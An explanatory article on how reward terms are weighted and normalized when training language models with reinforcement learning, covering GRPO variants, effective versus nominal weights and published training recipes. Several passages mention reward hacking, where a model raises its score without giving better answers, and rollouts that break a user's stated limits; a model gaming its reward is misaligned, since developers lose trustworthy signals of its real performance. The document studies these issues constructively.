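# Weighting and Normalizing Reward Terms When Training Language Models

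## Reward terms, weights and advantages

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own responses. The model answers a prompt, a scorer outside the model grades the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict large amounts of text and usually after it has imitated worked examples. A person or program must be able to score each attempt, but nobody needs to write out the correct answer in advance. One complete attempt is called a rollout. It can be a single paragraph or a long session in which a coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands.

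The simplest version uses one score. But developers usually want a response to be correct, reasonably short, in the right format and faithful to what the user asked for. So they compute several scores, called reward terms, and combine them into one composite reward, most often a weighted sum. The weights alone don't determine how much the model learns from each term, because the terms differ in range and in how often and how widely they vary, and the composite reward goes through a normalization step before it is used to update the model. A model can therefore learn mostly from one of two equally weighted terms.

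### What goes into the reward

A verifier outcome is a score, usually 0 or 1, that a program computes by checking, for example, whether the unit tests pass or the final number matches. A judge score is a grade from a language model, or from a reward model trained to predict human preferences. Its scale has no natural unit. Nothing fixes how much better an 8 is than a 6, and the developer could equally have asked for marks out of 100. A penalty term is a negative score for an unwanted feature, such as excess length or an edit that the user ruled out. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, says that training against a learned judge teaches a model "taste", while training against a program teaches it "judgment".

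All of these appear together in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding agent from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The main term gives full reward only if the agent's patch passes every test that exposed the bug and every test that passed before the change. Penalties for repeated text, garbled characters, malformed tool calls and too many tool calls at once apply whether or not the task succeeded. Failed runs can still get some reward for finding the right files and passing some of the tests. Otherwise, a near miss and a hopeless run would both score zero, and the model would learn nothing from the difference. A judge model also scores the whole run against a rubric that covers how the agent diagnosed the fault, whether it checked its fix, and how sensibly it worked.

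Kuaishou's engineers added the judge because rules cope well with test outcomes and tool misuse, but whether an agent tested enough or changed its approach at the right moment depends on context. They expected that an exhaustive set of hard-coded rules would punish legitimate exploration along with bad habits. The raw judge model did not follow the rubric strictly, so they trained it by reinforcement learning on runs that people had annotated. Its composite reward was the share of real violations it found minus a penalty for each false alarm.

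Reward terms can also be classified by role, separately from their type of score. A task term scores whether the agent completed the task, and is usually a verifier outcome. An intent term scores whether the response does what the user asked, within the limits the user set. It often needs a judge, because most requests do not come with a program that can check them. KAT-Coder's rubric grades good engineering practice, which only partly overlaps with the user's intent.

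### From scores to advantages

A score of 7 is poor on a prompt where the model usually gets 9 and excellent on one where it usually gets 3. Training therefore uses the advantage, a signed number that sets how strongly the update makes a rollout more or less likely. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm that KAT-Coder uses, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes the second network and instead compares each rollout with other attempts at the same prompt, a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

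The procedure starts by sampling a group of rollouts for one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; the default in TRL, an open-source training library, is 8, according to the documentation page Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. Next, the scorer grades each rollout. Take a small group of four in which one attempt passes, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 leaves 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. Dividing by the standard deviation of the four rewards, about 0.43, gives advantages of roughly 1.73 and −0.58. For rollout i with reward rᵢ, the formula is

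Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation (sd) run over the group. Some implementations compute the standard deviation with one less than the group size in the denominator, which shrinks every advantage in the group by the same factor and changes no ranking.

The update then raises the probability of the successful rollout and lowers that of the three failures, each in proportion to its advantage. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update also lowers the probability of a good line of code in a failed rollout. Two mechanisms limit how far the model moves, and both act after the reward terms have been combined into one number. First, the training objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when the model sampled it, and clips that ratio, commonly to between 0.8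 and 1.2. If a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability past the upper limit doesn't increase the objective further. Second, a separate penalty can keep the model close to a reference copy of itself. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04 for this penalty, and TRL leaves it off by default.

When every rollout in a group has the same reward, the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation are all zero, so the advantage is zero divided by zero. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) follows the natural convention of setting it to zero, so the group adds nothing to the update. The same happens in any method that subtracts the group mean, whatever it divides by afterwards. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which trained models to multiply four-digit numbers, divided by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation, and prompts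 whose samples were all right or all wrong still contributed no gradient.

When most of a group gets the same score, the group still contributes to the gradient, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages average exactly one in any group whose scores differ at all. With one success in eight, for example, the seven failures get advantages of about −0.38 each and the success gets 2.65. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) warns that the advantages in such a group go toward zero, along with its contribution to the gradient, but only the majority's advantages do so.

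### Where the normalization goes

GRPO originally used a single reward. With several reward terms, the developer must decide whether to add them before or after normalizing, and whether to divide by a standard deviation at all. In the table below, rₖᵢ is the score of rollout i on term k, wₖ is the weight of that term, and Sᵢ = Σₖ wₖ rₖᵢ is the weighted sum. The table gives the advantage under each option, with all means and standard deviations taken within the group.

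| Option | Advantage of rollout i | Setting in TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Joint normalization | (Sᵢ − mean(S)) / sd(S) | sum_then_normalize (the default) |
| Per-term normalization | Σₖ wₖ (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / sd(rₖ) | normalize_then_sum |
| Mean-only normalization | Sᵢ − mean(S) | sum_then_normalize, with scale_rewards set to none |

Feeding a weighted sum into unmodified GRPO produces joint normalization, which *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes as the general practice in work with several rewards. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) uses per-term normalization without weights. NVIDIA's GDPO method adds weights and one more step. After summing the standardized terms, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, across all prompts, so that the advantages do not grow as the developer adds terms. TRL's per-term setting includes this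 step.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced mean-only normalization in Dr. GRPO, its variant of GRPO, to correct a "question-level difficulty bias" rather than to combine reward terms. Dividing by the standard deviation gives very hard and very easy prompts extra influence. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a prompt that the model solves with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it doubles the deviations on a prompt the model solves half the time and multiplies them by about ten on a prompt it solves 1% of the time. It is debatable whether this is a flaw. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division changes the objective from the success rate to an arcsine transform of it, and that both objectives reach their maximum when the model solves every prompt. Developers do use the mean-only form. For example,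 *ExecCritic* (2026), which trained a Qwen model to write tests for software repairs, reports subtracting the group mean without dividing by the group standard deviation.

### Nominal and effective weight

A term's nominal weight is the coefficient that a developer assigns to it. Its effective weight is its influence on the advantage after accounting for the term's spread and the normalization. In *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, Shear and Nath (2024) take this distinction from educational measurement, credit it to 1970 work by Wang and Stanley, and apply it to Colorado's school ratings.

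Colorado bases its rating of elementary and middle schools 40 percent on pupils' achievement and 60 percent on their growth, since the state regards growth as the better sign of a good school. Across 1,651 schools and school sections, however, achievement scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 22.4 percentage points against 16.2 for growth. Shear and Nath define the effective weight of a component by its contribution to the variance of the total, namely

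dₖ = wₖ² Var(Yₖ) + Σⱼ≠ₖ wₖ wⱼ Cov(Yₖ, Yⱼ)

where Yₖ is the component's score. Given the correlation of 0.52 between achievement and growth, the two shares come to roughly 47 and 53 percent. Had both components spread equally, the same formula would give 37 and 63. Growth keeps its lead, but most of the margin that the state intended is gone, and nobody decided to remove it.

Shear and Nath add that effective weight has no single correct definition, because influence can mean several things. For rewards in GRPO, a simpler measure than a share of variance is the factor that multiplies a term's standardized score in the advantage. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that under joint normalization this factor is the term's nominal weight times its standard deviation within the group, divided by the standard deviation of the sum.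 All terms share that divisor, so their relative influence depends on weight times standard deviation. Under mean-only normalization, the factor is the same product without the divisor, and under per-term normalization it is the nominal weight alone, up to any rescaling over the batch.

A term's average does not affect the advantages, because subtracting the group mean removes whatever the rollouts have in common. A lenient judge that adds 3 points to every grade changes no advantage, and neither does a length penalty of −0.5 that falls on all the rollouts in a group. Only differences between rollouts for the same prompt matter. If every rollout in a group has the same score on some term, the group is a tied group for that term, and the term has no influence there, whatever its nominal weight. The other terms may still differ, as when four patches all pass the tests but get four different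 grades from the judge.

A test score can vary widely across the training data and still tie in nearly every group, because the model always solves some prompts and never solves others. These ties are easy to miss on a training dashboard. TRL logs the standard deviation of the summed reward over the full batch, which mixes variation between prompts with variation within them. It also logs the fraction of samples whose group has no spread in reward, which comes closer to what the update depends on.

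### Four attempts at one request

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to fix a failing test without changing the public interface, meaning the function names and arguments that other people's code relies on. The developer trains the agent with two reward terms that have equal nominal weights. The task term is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The intent term is a judge's grade from 1 to 10 for how well the agent kept to the request. The model samples four rollouts.

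| Rollout | Tests (0 or 1) | Intent (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 6 |

Rollout A passes the tests but follows the user's request poorly, perhaps because it renamed a function the user wanted left alone. Rollout C stays well within the user's limits but fails the tests.

Deciding which of them training should favour depends only partly on weights. B is better than A because both pass the tests and B keeps closer to the request. B is also better than D, which has the same grade for intent but fails the tests. C is better than D because both fail and C has the higher grade. That leaves B and C for first place, and the two terms rank them differently, since B works but strays somewhat from the request, while C respects the request but doesn't work. People could reasonably disagree about which is better. A fix that breaks the interface may be worse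 than no fix in a library with thousands of users, but the break may hardly matter in a private script.

It is unclear what equal weights make equal, because one step on the tests covers the whole range from failure to success, while one step on the judge's scale covers a ninth of its range. The number of intent points a passed test is worth depends on the formula as well as the weights, and the training configuration doesn't state that number. This leaves open whether the developer's choice of weights or the arithmetic applied afterward sets the priority between the request and the result.

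## The scales used in published training recipes

Technical reports name the reward terms that developers combined, and some give every coefficient. *Magistral* (2025), one of the fullest accounts, describes how the French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model on maths and programming problems. A response earns 0.1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places, and another 0.9 if the answer is correct. If either is misplaced, the response earns 0 and its answer is not checked. A response loses up to 0.1 if it is close to the maximum length, and gains 0.1 if it keeps to the language of the question.

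With these numbers, the smaller terms can never outweigh correctness. A wrong answer that is short, tidy and in the right language gets 0.2, while a correct answer that rambles and mixes languages still gets 0.9.

### Six recipes with their numbers

Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-plus on maths problems using a correctness score that depends on response length (*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, 2025). A correct answer scores 1.0 up to 25,600 tokens, then the score falls to 0.5 at the maximum length. A wrong answer scores between −1.0 and −0.5, with the shortest scoring lowest because the engineers wanted the model to think longer when it was failing. The correctness score has a weight of 8/13 and a repetition penalty has a weight of 1/13. These weights don't add up to one, possibly because the engineers dropped other terms.

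Four more recipes are for other types of task. *FEVO* (2025) covers financial reasoning, *MAGE* (2026) trains agents to play games and complete tasks, and *OmniSapiens* (2026) trains a model to interpret social behaviour. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write Python programs that are both correct and fast. The table gives each term's weighted contribution to the total.

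| Recipe | Task term | Format or validity | Length or repetition | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | 0.9 if correct | 0.1 | 0 to −0.1 | 0.1 for keeping to one language |
| *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* | 0.31 to 0.62 if correct, −0.62 to −0.31 if wrong | replaces the task term with −0.31 or −0.62 | length sits inside the task term; repetition costs about 0.08 in a response that only repeats one phrase | none |
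| *FEVO* | 2.0 if correct, −1.5 if wrong | replaces the task term with −2.0 | none | −0.5 for mixed language |
| *MAGE* | 10 for success, −10 for failure, 0 if unresolved | −0.5 for invalid actions | 0 to −1 | none |
| *OmniSapiens* | 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 | coefficient of 0.75 | none |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.60 for passing all tests, 0.25 for running without errors | 0.05 each for format, syntax and compilation | none | 0 to 0.30 for resembling a reference program, 0 to 0.20 for speed |

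The ratios within a row matter more than the absolute sizes. Multiplying every number in a row by ten changes nothing once the training code divides by a standard deviation, so the 10 in MAGE is not a stronger reward than the 0.9 in Magistral. In MAGE, success and failure differ by 20 points and the longest response loses 1 point, so length can hardly affect the ranking of two runs unless they had the same outcome. In Magistral, the gap between right and wrong answers is nine times the largest length penalty. OmniSapiens gives length a coefficient almost as large as the task's, so a length penalty of −1 would cancel nearly all the credit for a correct answer.

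None of the six recipes contains a general intent term. The closest is the language reward, because most people want an answer in the language they wrote in. FEVO's version subtracts 0.5 only if a response is neither mostly Chinese nor mostly English, so an English answer to a Chinese question is not penalized. Mistral added its version, which compares the languages of the question, the reasoning and the answer, after early models mixed English, Chinese and Russian words.

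*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, adds the share of words in the target language directly to the reward, with no coefficient. The term's effective weight may be small, even though its nominal weight is much larger than Mistral's 0.1, because a response with 95% of its words in the right language gets only 0.05 more reward than one with 90%. DeepSeek's engineers compared results with and without the term and found that it slightly lowered the model's performance. They kept it because people found the output more readable.

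Published recipes show which weights developers used, but they are poor evidence that those weights were right. Mistral's engineers report that their model switches languages very little and reasons as well as before. However, they also translated a tenth of their English problems into six other languages, so the report doesn't show whether the 0.1 weight on the language term was needed or whether 0.02 would have been enough. DeepSeek's comparison shows how much the language term reduced performance, but it doesn't vary the term's weight. Reports also usually describe the final configuration and include little about the ones the developers tried and abandoned.

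### Reports that leave the weights out

The relative weights in DeepSeek-R1 are harder to determine for its second stage of training, which added general requests to the maths and code. The total reward adds a rule-based reward for reasoning problems, a reward model's score for general ones, a format reward and the language share. The accuracy and format rewards have equal weights, but the main text gives no range for the reward model's score, so a reader can't work out how much a correctly placed tag counts relative to that score. DeepSeek's engineers also limited the reward model's influence, much as a smaller weight would, by using it only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. They had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to raise its score without giving better answers.

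*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives less detail than its predecessor. According to the report, DeepSeek used different length penalties for three reasoning modes and replaced the separate reward model with the model under training, which acts as a judge and follows a rubric. The post-training section gives no coefficients or scales for any of this. DeepSeek also avoided one large weighted sum by training more than ten specialist models, each with its own rewards, and then training a single model to imitate them all. The formula for that last step weights the specialists instead of reward terms, and the report doesn't list those weights either.

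According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses a self-critique reward based on pairwise comparisons, and Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates in a tournament. The paper adds that none of the reports on Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 states whether the judge's scores are calibrated, meaning whether they match how often the judged responses are good.

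### Verifier outcomes are all-or-nothing

A reward of 0 is harder to interpret than a passed test. In *Jais 3* (2026), about a model built mainly for Arabic, a program earns credit only if it passes every test case. A maths answer gets 0 unless it gives a single final statement after the prescribed Arabic marker, even if the mathematics is right. A correct solution with a labelling mistake therefore gets the same reward as a hopeless attempt.

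The spread of a verifier outcome depends on how often the model succeeds, so a fixed coefficient gives the task term more influence on some prompts than on others, and its influence shrinks as the model nears mastery of a prompt. Often there is no spread. In a run by Agnihotri and Kapoor on maths problems, 57% of the groups of eight answers were all correct or all incorrect.

Developers can change a reward term's effective weight without changing its assigned weight. Mistral's engineers sampled 16 solutions to each maths problem and removed problems that the model almost always or never solved, which helped cut the set from 501,000 problems to 38,000. Correctness varies between rollouts on the remaining problems, so the filter presumably raised the effective weight of the 0.9 reward for a correct answer. For code, they drew 20 tests at random from those available but used the same 20 for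 every rollout in a group, so that identical programs would not receive different rewards.

Partial credit, the other common remedy, also ranks failed programs against each other. In the recipe from Hu and colleagues, a program earns small amounts for valid syntax, for compiling and for running, and up to 0.30 for resembling the reference solution. A program that passes all the tests gets at least 1.00 and one that fails gets at most 0.70, so passing programs always score higher. The ordering among failures is odder. A program that crashes but closely resembles the reference can score 0.45, while one that runs to the end, gives a wrong result and looks nothing like the reference scores 0.40. Hu and colleagues may have wanted this, since a near-copy could be one typo away from working, but the ordering isn't apparent from reading the weights one at a time.

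### Penalties are usually zero

Most penalty terms have no effect until something goes wrong. The length penalty in MAGE is zero up to half the maximum length, and the one in Magistral is zero until a response nears the cutoff. Such a term therefore doesn't vary within most groups. When one rollout in eight incurs a fixed penalty, the term's standard deviation within that group rises to about a third of the penalty's size. The term looks unimportant when averaged over all of training, but in a few groups it may be the largest influence on the update.

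A large penalty can outweigh the other reward terms in any group where a rollout incurs it. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) trains agents for social conversations with a judge score between 0 and 1, multiplied by a factor for length, and replaces the whole reward with −2 if the format is wrong. Suppose seven rollouts have rewards spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.8 and the eighth gets 0.7. Under joint normalization, the advantages of the rollouts at 0.6 and 0.8 differ by about 3.2. If the eighth rollout breaks the format instead, the standard deviation rises to about 0.9 and that difference shrinks to 0.22, so the update teaches the model much more about formatting than about conversation.

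Thresholds cause a different problem, which is a sudden jump in the penalty. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, wanted to stop a model from announcing the answer to a medical question before reasoning. Their penalty is based on how similar the reasoning is to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". It is zero below a threshold and equals the similarity above it. If the threshold were 0.7, a similarity of 0.69 would incur no penalty, while a similarity of 0.71 would incur a penalty of 0.71 times the weight. Two nearly identical responses could fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the difference in their rewards would affect the update. The developer tunes the weights and therefore controls the size of this jump.

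A penalty can also encourage a model to output nothing. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that transcribes document pages, lists thirty-four scores and penalties, each between 0 and 1. Its developers penalize outputs that are too long but decided against a penalty for short ones, because an empty output could then score higher than a transcription of half the page. An empty output presumably avoids most of the other penalties, as it contains no text that could have errors. The developers instead reduce the credit for content when the length is far off. They group the components into panels and normalize the panel weights to sum to one. These weights are not shares of influence on the reward, since the scores of a panel whose penalties rarely apply will vary little whatever its weight. *Jais 3* caps the reward for a response with any of four severe failures, so that other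 terms cannot make up for the failure.

### Judge scores cluster and drift

When a judge gives every response a numeric score, small differences between the scores often hide what are effectively ties. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to plan trips and write research reports. As the agents improved, the judge gave nearly all of a group's rollouts scores between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the judge scored the same rollouts many times, the scores for a single rollout varied about as much as the scores of different rollouts. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation enlarges this noise along with any real differences, so the model may learn largely from chance. The published demonstration uses one example query, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

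Clustering reduces the judge's effective weight. Scores spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.9 have a standard deviation of about 0.03, while verifier outcomes on a prompt that the model solves half the time have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two terms are added with a weight of 1 each, the verifier has about seventeen times the effective weight of the judge, even though both use a 0-to-1 scale. If the judge supplies the intent term, what the user requested has little influence on the reward for such a prompt.

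Scores can also drift when a judge rates one response at a time. With no fixed reference point, it may give a 6 and a 7 to two responses of the same quality. *AffectOmni* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason to show the judge all the candidates together.

Scores from a trained reward model can't be compared across prompts, partly because of how the model is trained. The usual kind, called a Bradley–Terry model, learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. It gives each response a score s and predicts that people will prefer A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes no prediction, and nothing in training prevents such offsets. Subtracting the group mean removes them, but it doesn't correct for scores that spread widely on some prompts and narrowly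 on others. When the spread varies in this way, the balance between the reward model and the other terms shifts from prompt to prompt.

### Rescaling a term before the sum

The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed mean from the judge's scores and divide by a fixed standard deviation, both measured on a sample before training. The subtraction has no effect in a method that already removes the group mean, and the division only changes the weight. Dividing is still a sensible way to choose the weight, because it replaces an arbitrary scale with a measured one. The measurement goes out of date as the model improves and its scores bunch together. Ichihara and colleagues included fixed statistics like these in their tests of MO-GRPO.

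Matching the ranges of the reward terms is more common, but it does not equalize their spreads. A term that can range from 0 to 1 may still have scores only between 0.8 and 0.9. OmniSapiens rescales the similarity between an answer and its reference to between 0 and 1 to match the other rewards. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a paper on long-form writing, describes a baseline that scores each rubric item from 0 to 1, takes a weighted average of the scores, and weights the result equally with a format reward.

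A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), maps a reward model's unbounded score s to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps a single extreme score from dominating a group. It also shrinks the differences between high scores, so a model that already writes good responses gets almost no extra reward for better ones. Moving from a raw score of 0 to 1 raises the result from 0.50 to 0.73, but moving from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993.

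Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023 with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used one score at a time rather than adding the two. It used the safety score if the prompt was marked as potentially unsafe or if the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The chosen score still had to be balanced against the penalty for moving too far from the original model, so Meta reversed the sigmoid and standardized the result.

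Thresholding makes a judge's score binary, like a verifier's. Wang and colleagues ask whether a model's account of a video attends to the people in it and whether it gets the order of events right, and score each answer 0 or 1, with a weight of 0.2. Yes-or-no scores are well spread whenever the judge's answers differ, but a borderline response may get the full reward or none of it by luck. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares yes-or-no scores with probabilities. In the first version, a judge model writes yes or no for each item of a rubric. In the second, a small classifier attached to a frozen judge model gives the probability that the response meets the item. Both versions use the same rubric weights, but only the second can give a doubtful case part of an item's weight.

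Ranking rollouts against each other avoids absolute scores. One baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* compares every pair of responses and uses each response's share of wins as its reward. This takes 120 comparisons for a group of 16, and Zhang and colleagues judge each pair twice, with the order reversed, because judges tend to favour a particular position. To save time, they compare 15 sampled rollouts with one that the model produced without random sampling, then use the results to seed a knockout tournament. This takes about 30 comparisons, and they report that the ranking is nearly as accurate as the full one. Models trained this way did much better than those trained with ordinary GRPO, both on the travel and research benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues built and on three public writing benchmarks.

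Ranks also give a term a predictable weight. If eight responses have win rates evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about 0.33 regardless of how the judge tends to score. But it is still about 0.33 when the responses are practically the same and the ranking is guesswork. Ranks also don't show how much worse one response is than another, so a rollout that deleted the user's files may rank just one place below one that misnamed a variable.

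Wang and colleagues show the judge all the candidates side by side and have it score each from 1 to 10. They don't explain in their method section how they convert these scores into the 0-or-1 terms in the reward. The scale matters because a term with a weight of 0.2 can change the total reward by at most 0.2 if it is scored 0 or 1, but by up to 1.8 if it is scored from 1 to 10.

### A judge whose 0.8 means 80%

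A calibrated judge's score can be read as the probability that a response is correct, so about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are correct. A 0.2 difference in its score then means the same as a 0.2 difference in a verifier's average outcome, which lets a developer compare the weights of the two terms on a common scale.

Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work at the company FuturixAI, tested such a reward with a judge that their company had built. It is a model of about 26 billion parameters with an extra component that outputs probabilities over a list of options instead of text. The judge reads a problem and a response and answers whether the final result is correct. It does this twice, with the options in both orders, and the researchers average the two probabilities. They then adjust the average p with the formula

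r = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and σ is the sigmoid function that reverses it. The two numbers a and b stretch and shift the judge's confidence. The researchers fitted them on 1,024 maths responses that four other models had written and that carried labels for correctness, and then left them alone. In separate tests without any training, about 100 labels were enough to get the best results.

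They used r as the only reward for training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 5,584 maths problems for 100 steps. They computed the advantage by subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the probabilities kept their scale. They then repeated the run with other rewards and left everything else unchanged. Before training, the model solved 72.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set. Training with the calibrated judge raised this to 76.8%, and a reward based on the real answers raised it to 76.9%. Random rewards gave 72.8%, so training on just any reward would not have produced the same gain.

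Training with a judge that was not given the answers therefore worked about as well as training with the answer key. It is less clear that calibration was the reason. The most informative comparison is with a second judge, built on the same underlying model, whose probabilities come from its next-word predictions. The run with that judge reached 75.5%, and the 1.3-point difference is within the noise for one run of each. More importantly, the researchers calibrated both judges with the same labels and formula. No run used an uncalibrated version of either judge, so the experiment compares two ways of getting a probability out of a model but doesn't show what calibration adds.

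During training, the researchers compared the judges' scores with the correct answers for all 25,600 rollouts in each run. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct answers was 0.074 for the company's judge and 0.141 for the other. The gap stayed steady as the model changed, which a developer would need in order to keep a weight fixed throughout a run.

The judge was less reliable on harder problems. When the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. With partial credit added for sound early steps, correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41. This gap was about a third of what an answer key would give, which would also reduce the term's effective weight in a composite reward. The researchers suggest recalibrating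 on about a hundred hard examples.

Intent terms would need their own labels, because an adjustment fitted on one kind of task can make calibration worse on another. The researchers applied their maths adjustment to IFEval, a set of requests with explicit instructions about the form of the answer. The gap fell slightly for their own judge, from 0.086 to 0.075, but rose for the other judge, from 0.199 to 0.300. Code was difficult for both judges. Of the programs the company's judge scored above 0.9 before any adjustment, only 74% worked, probably because a model that reads a program without running it can miss the unusual input that breaks it.

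Even with a perfectly calibrated judge, the developer still has to make the main decision, which is how many passed tests should offset one violation of the user's limits. The judge only estimates the probability that the agent stayed within those limits, such as 80%.

### Software defaults

A term's scale matters only if normalization preserves it, and the recipes normalize differently. DeepSeek-R1 uses joint normalization. Mistral's engineers also add the terms first, but they subtract only the group mean and then standardize over a larger batch of rollouts from many prompts. A length penalty of 0.05 in a group of correct answers therefore stays small next to the 0.9 difference between right and wrong answers in other groups. Wang and colleagues subtract the group mean and treat dividing by the standard deviation as optional.

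Joint normalization is the easy choice in TRL because it is the default. Liu and colleagues complain that developers have adopted it for several rewards without examining whether it is suitable. Switching TRL's `multi_objective_aggregation` setting to per-term normalization removes any scale the developer set through calibration, thresholds or fixed statistics, so only the weights still control the relative scale of the terms.

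## Normalizing the summed reward

Joint normalization adds the reward terms in whatever units the developer left them. With equal weights on the test result and the 1-to-10 intent grade, passing the tests adds as much reward as one intent point. If the developer first converts the grade to a 0-to-1 scale, passing the tests adds as much as nine points on the original scale. This choice of units determines whether training makes rollout A from the earlier example, which passed the tests but neglected the user's request, more or less likely.

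### Effective weights in one group

Let zₖᵢ = (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / sd(rₖ) be the standardized score of rollout i on term k, meaning the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the group mean. The rollout's weighted sum then differs from the group's mean sum by Σₖ wₖ sd(rₖ) zₖᵢ. Dividing by the standard deviation of the sum gives

Aᵢ = Σₖ eₖ zₖᵢ, with eₖ = wₖ sd(rₖ) / sd(S)

where eₖ is the effective weight of term k. As Girgis and colleagues note, eₖ depends on the spread of every term and on how the terms vary together, because both affect sd(S). The effective weights need not add up to one.

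The table applies the formula to the four rollouts, with a nominal weight of 1 on both terms.

| | Grade from 1 to 10 | Grade rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the test result | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of the intent grade | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation of the sum | 1.12 | 0.40 |
| Effective weight of the tests | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Effective weight of intent | 1.26 | 0.39 |
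| Advantage of A (passes, grade 4) | −1.34 | 0.69 |
| Advantage of B (passes, grade 6) | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Advantage of C (fails, grade 8) | 1.34 | −0.69 |
| Advantage of D (fails, grade 6) | −0.45 | −1.24 |

Training on the raw grade discourages A and favours C, which respected the user's limits but failed the tests. Rescaling the grade reverses both effects, even though the reward weights stay the same.

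If each intent point adds w to the reward, A's total is 0.5 − 2w above the group mean, so its advantage changes sign at w = 0.25. A's advantage is therefore negative with the raw grade (w = 1) and positive with the rescaled grade (w = 1/9). Ichihara and colleagues prove more generally that when two terms rank two rollouts in opposite order, the preference reverses when the ratio of the terms' scales passes the ratio of the two score differences. A and C differ by 1 on the tests and by 4 on intent, so their threshold is w = 0.25. For B and C the threshold is 0.5. A developer who wants B first and C second, arguably the most sensible order here, needs a w between 0.25 and 0.5, which neither the raw nor the rescaled grade provides.

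### How closely the advantage follows a term

A different measure of influence is the correlation between a term's scores and the advantage. Ichihara and colleagues show that it equals

Corr(rₖ, A) = (σₖ² + Xₖ) / (σₖ σ)

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the term after weighting, σ is the standard deviation of the sum, and Xₖ adds up the term's covariances with all the other weighted terms. They assume an unlimited number of samples. The formula is also exact in a group of any size if every quantity comes from that group, but its value then varies from group to group.

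When the terms are uncorrelated, Xₖ is zero and the correlation equals the effective weight. Ichihara and colleagues simulate two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The formula gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the second reward.

When reward terms are correlated, giving a term a positive nominal weight doesn't guarantee that training improves it, even on average. In the group of four, the tests and the intent grade have a correlation of −0.71, because the more careful rollouts tended to fail. With the raw grade, the tests have an effective weight of 0.45 but a correlation with the advantage of −0.45. Passing the tests still raises the advantage of a rollout with a given intent grade. But the two rollouts that passed have an average advantage of −0.45, and the two that failed average 0.45, so on this prompt the update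 favours failing the tests. With the rescaled grade, the intent term instead has a negative correlation with the advantage, about −0.49.

### What the shared divisor changes

The standard deviation in the denominator comes from the identity

Var(S) = Σₖ Σⱼ wₖ wⱼ Cov(rₖ, rⱼ)

in which the covariance of a term with itself is its variance. For the raw grades this is 0.25 + 2 − 1 = 1.25, where the −1 comes from the negative relation between the tests and intent. Terms that rise and fall together enlarge the divisor and shrink every advantage in the group, while opposed terms do the reverse.

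A single term with a large scale can determine nearly all of the divisor. Hu and colleagues give an example with four rollouts and three rewards. The first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, and the third is only weakly related to either. The third has a variance of about 14.2, which is 91% of the variance of the sum, so removing the correlation between the first two would change the divisor by only about 1%.

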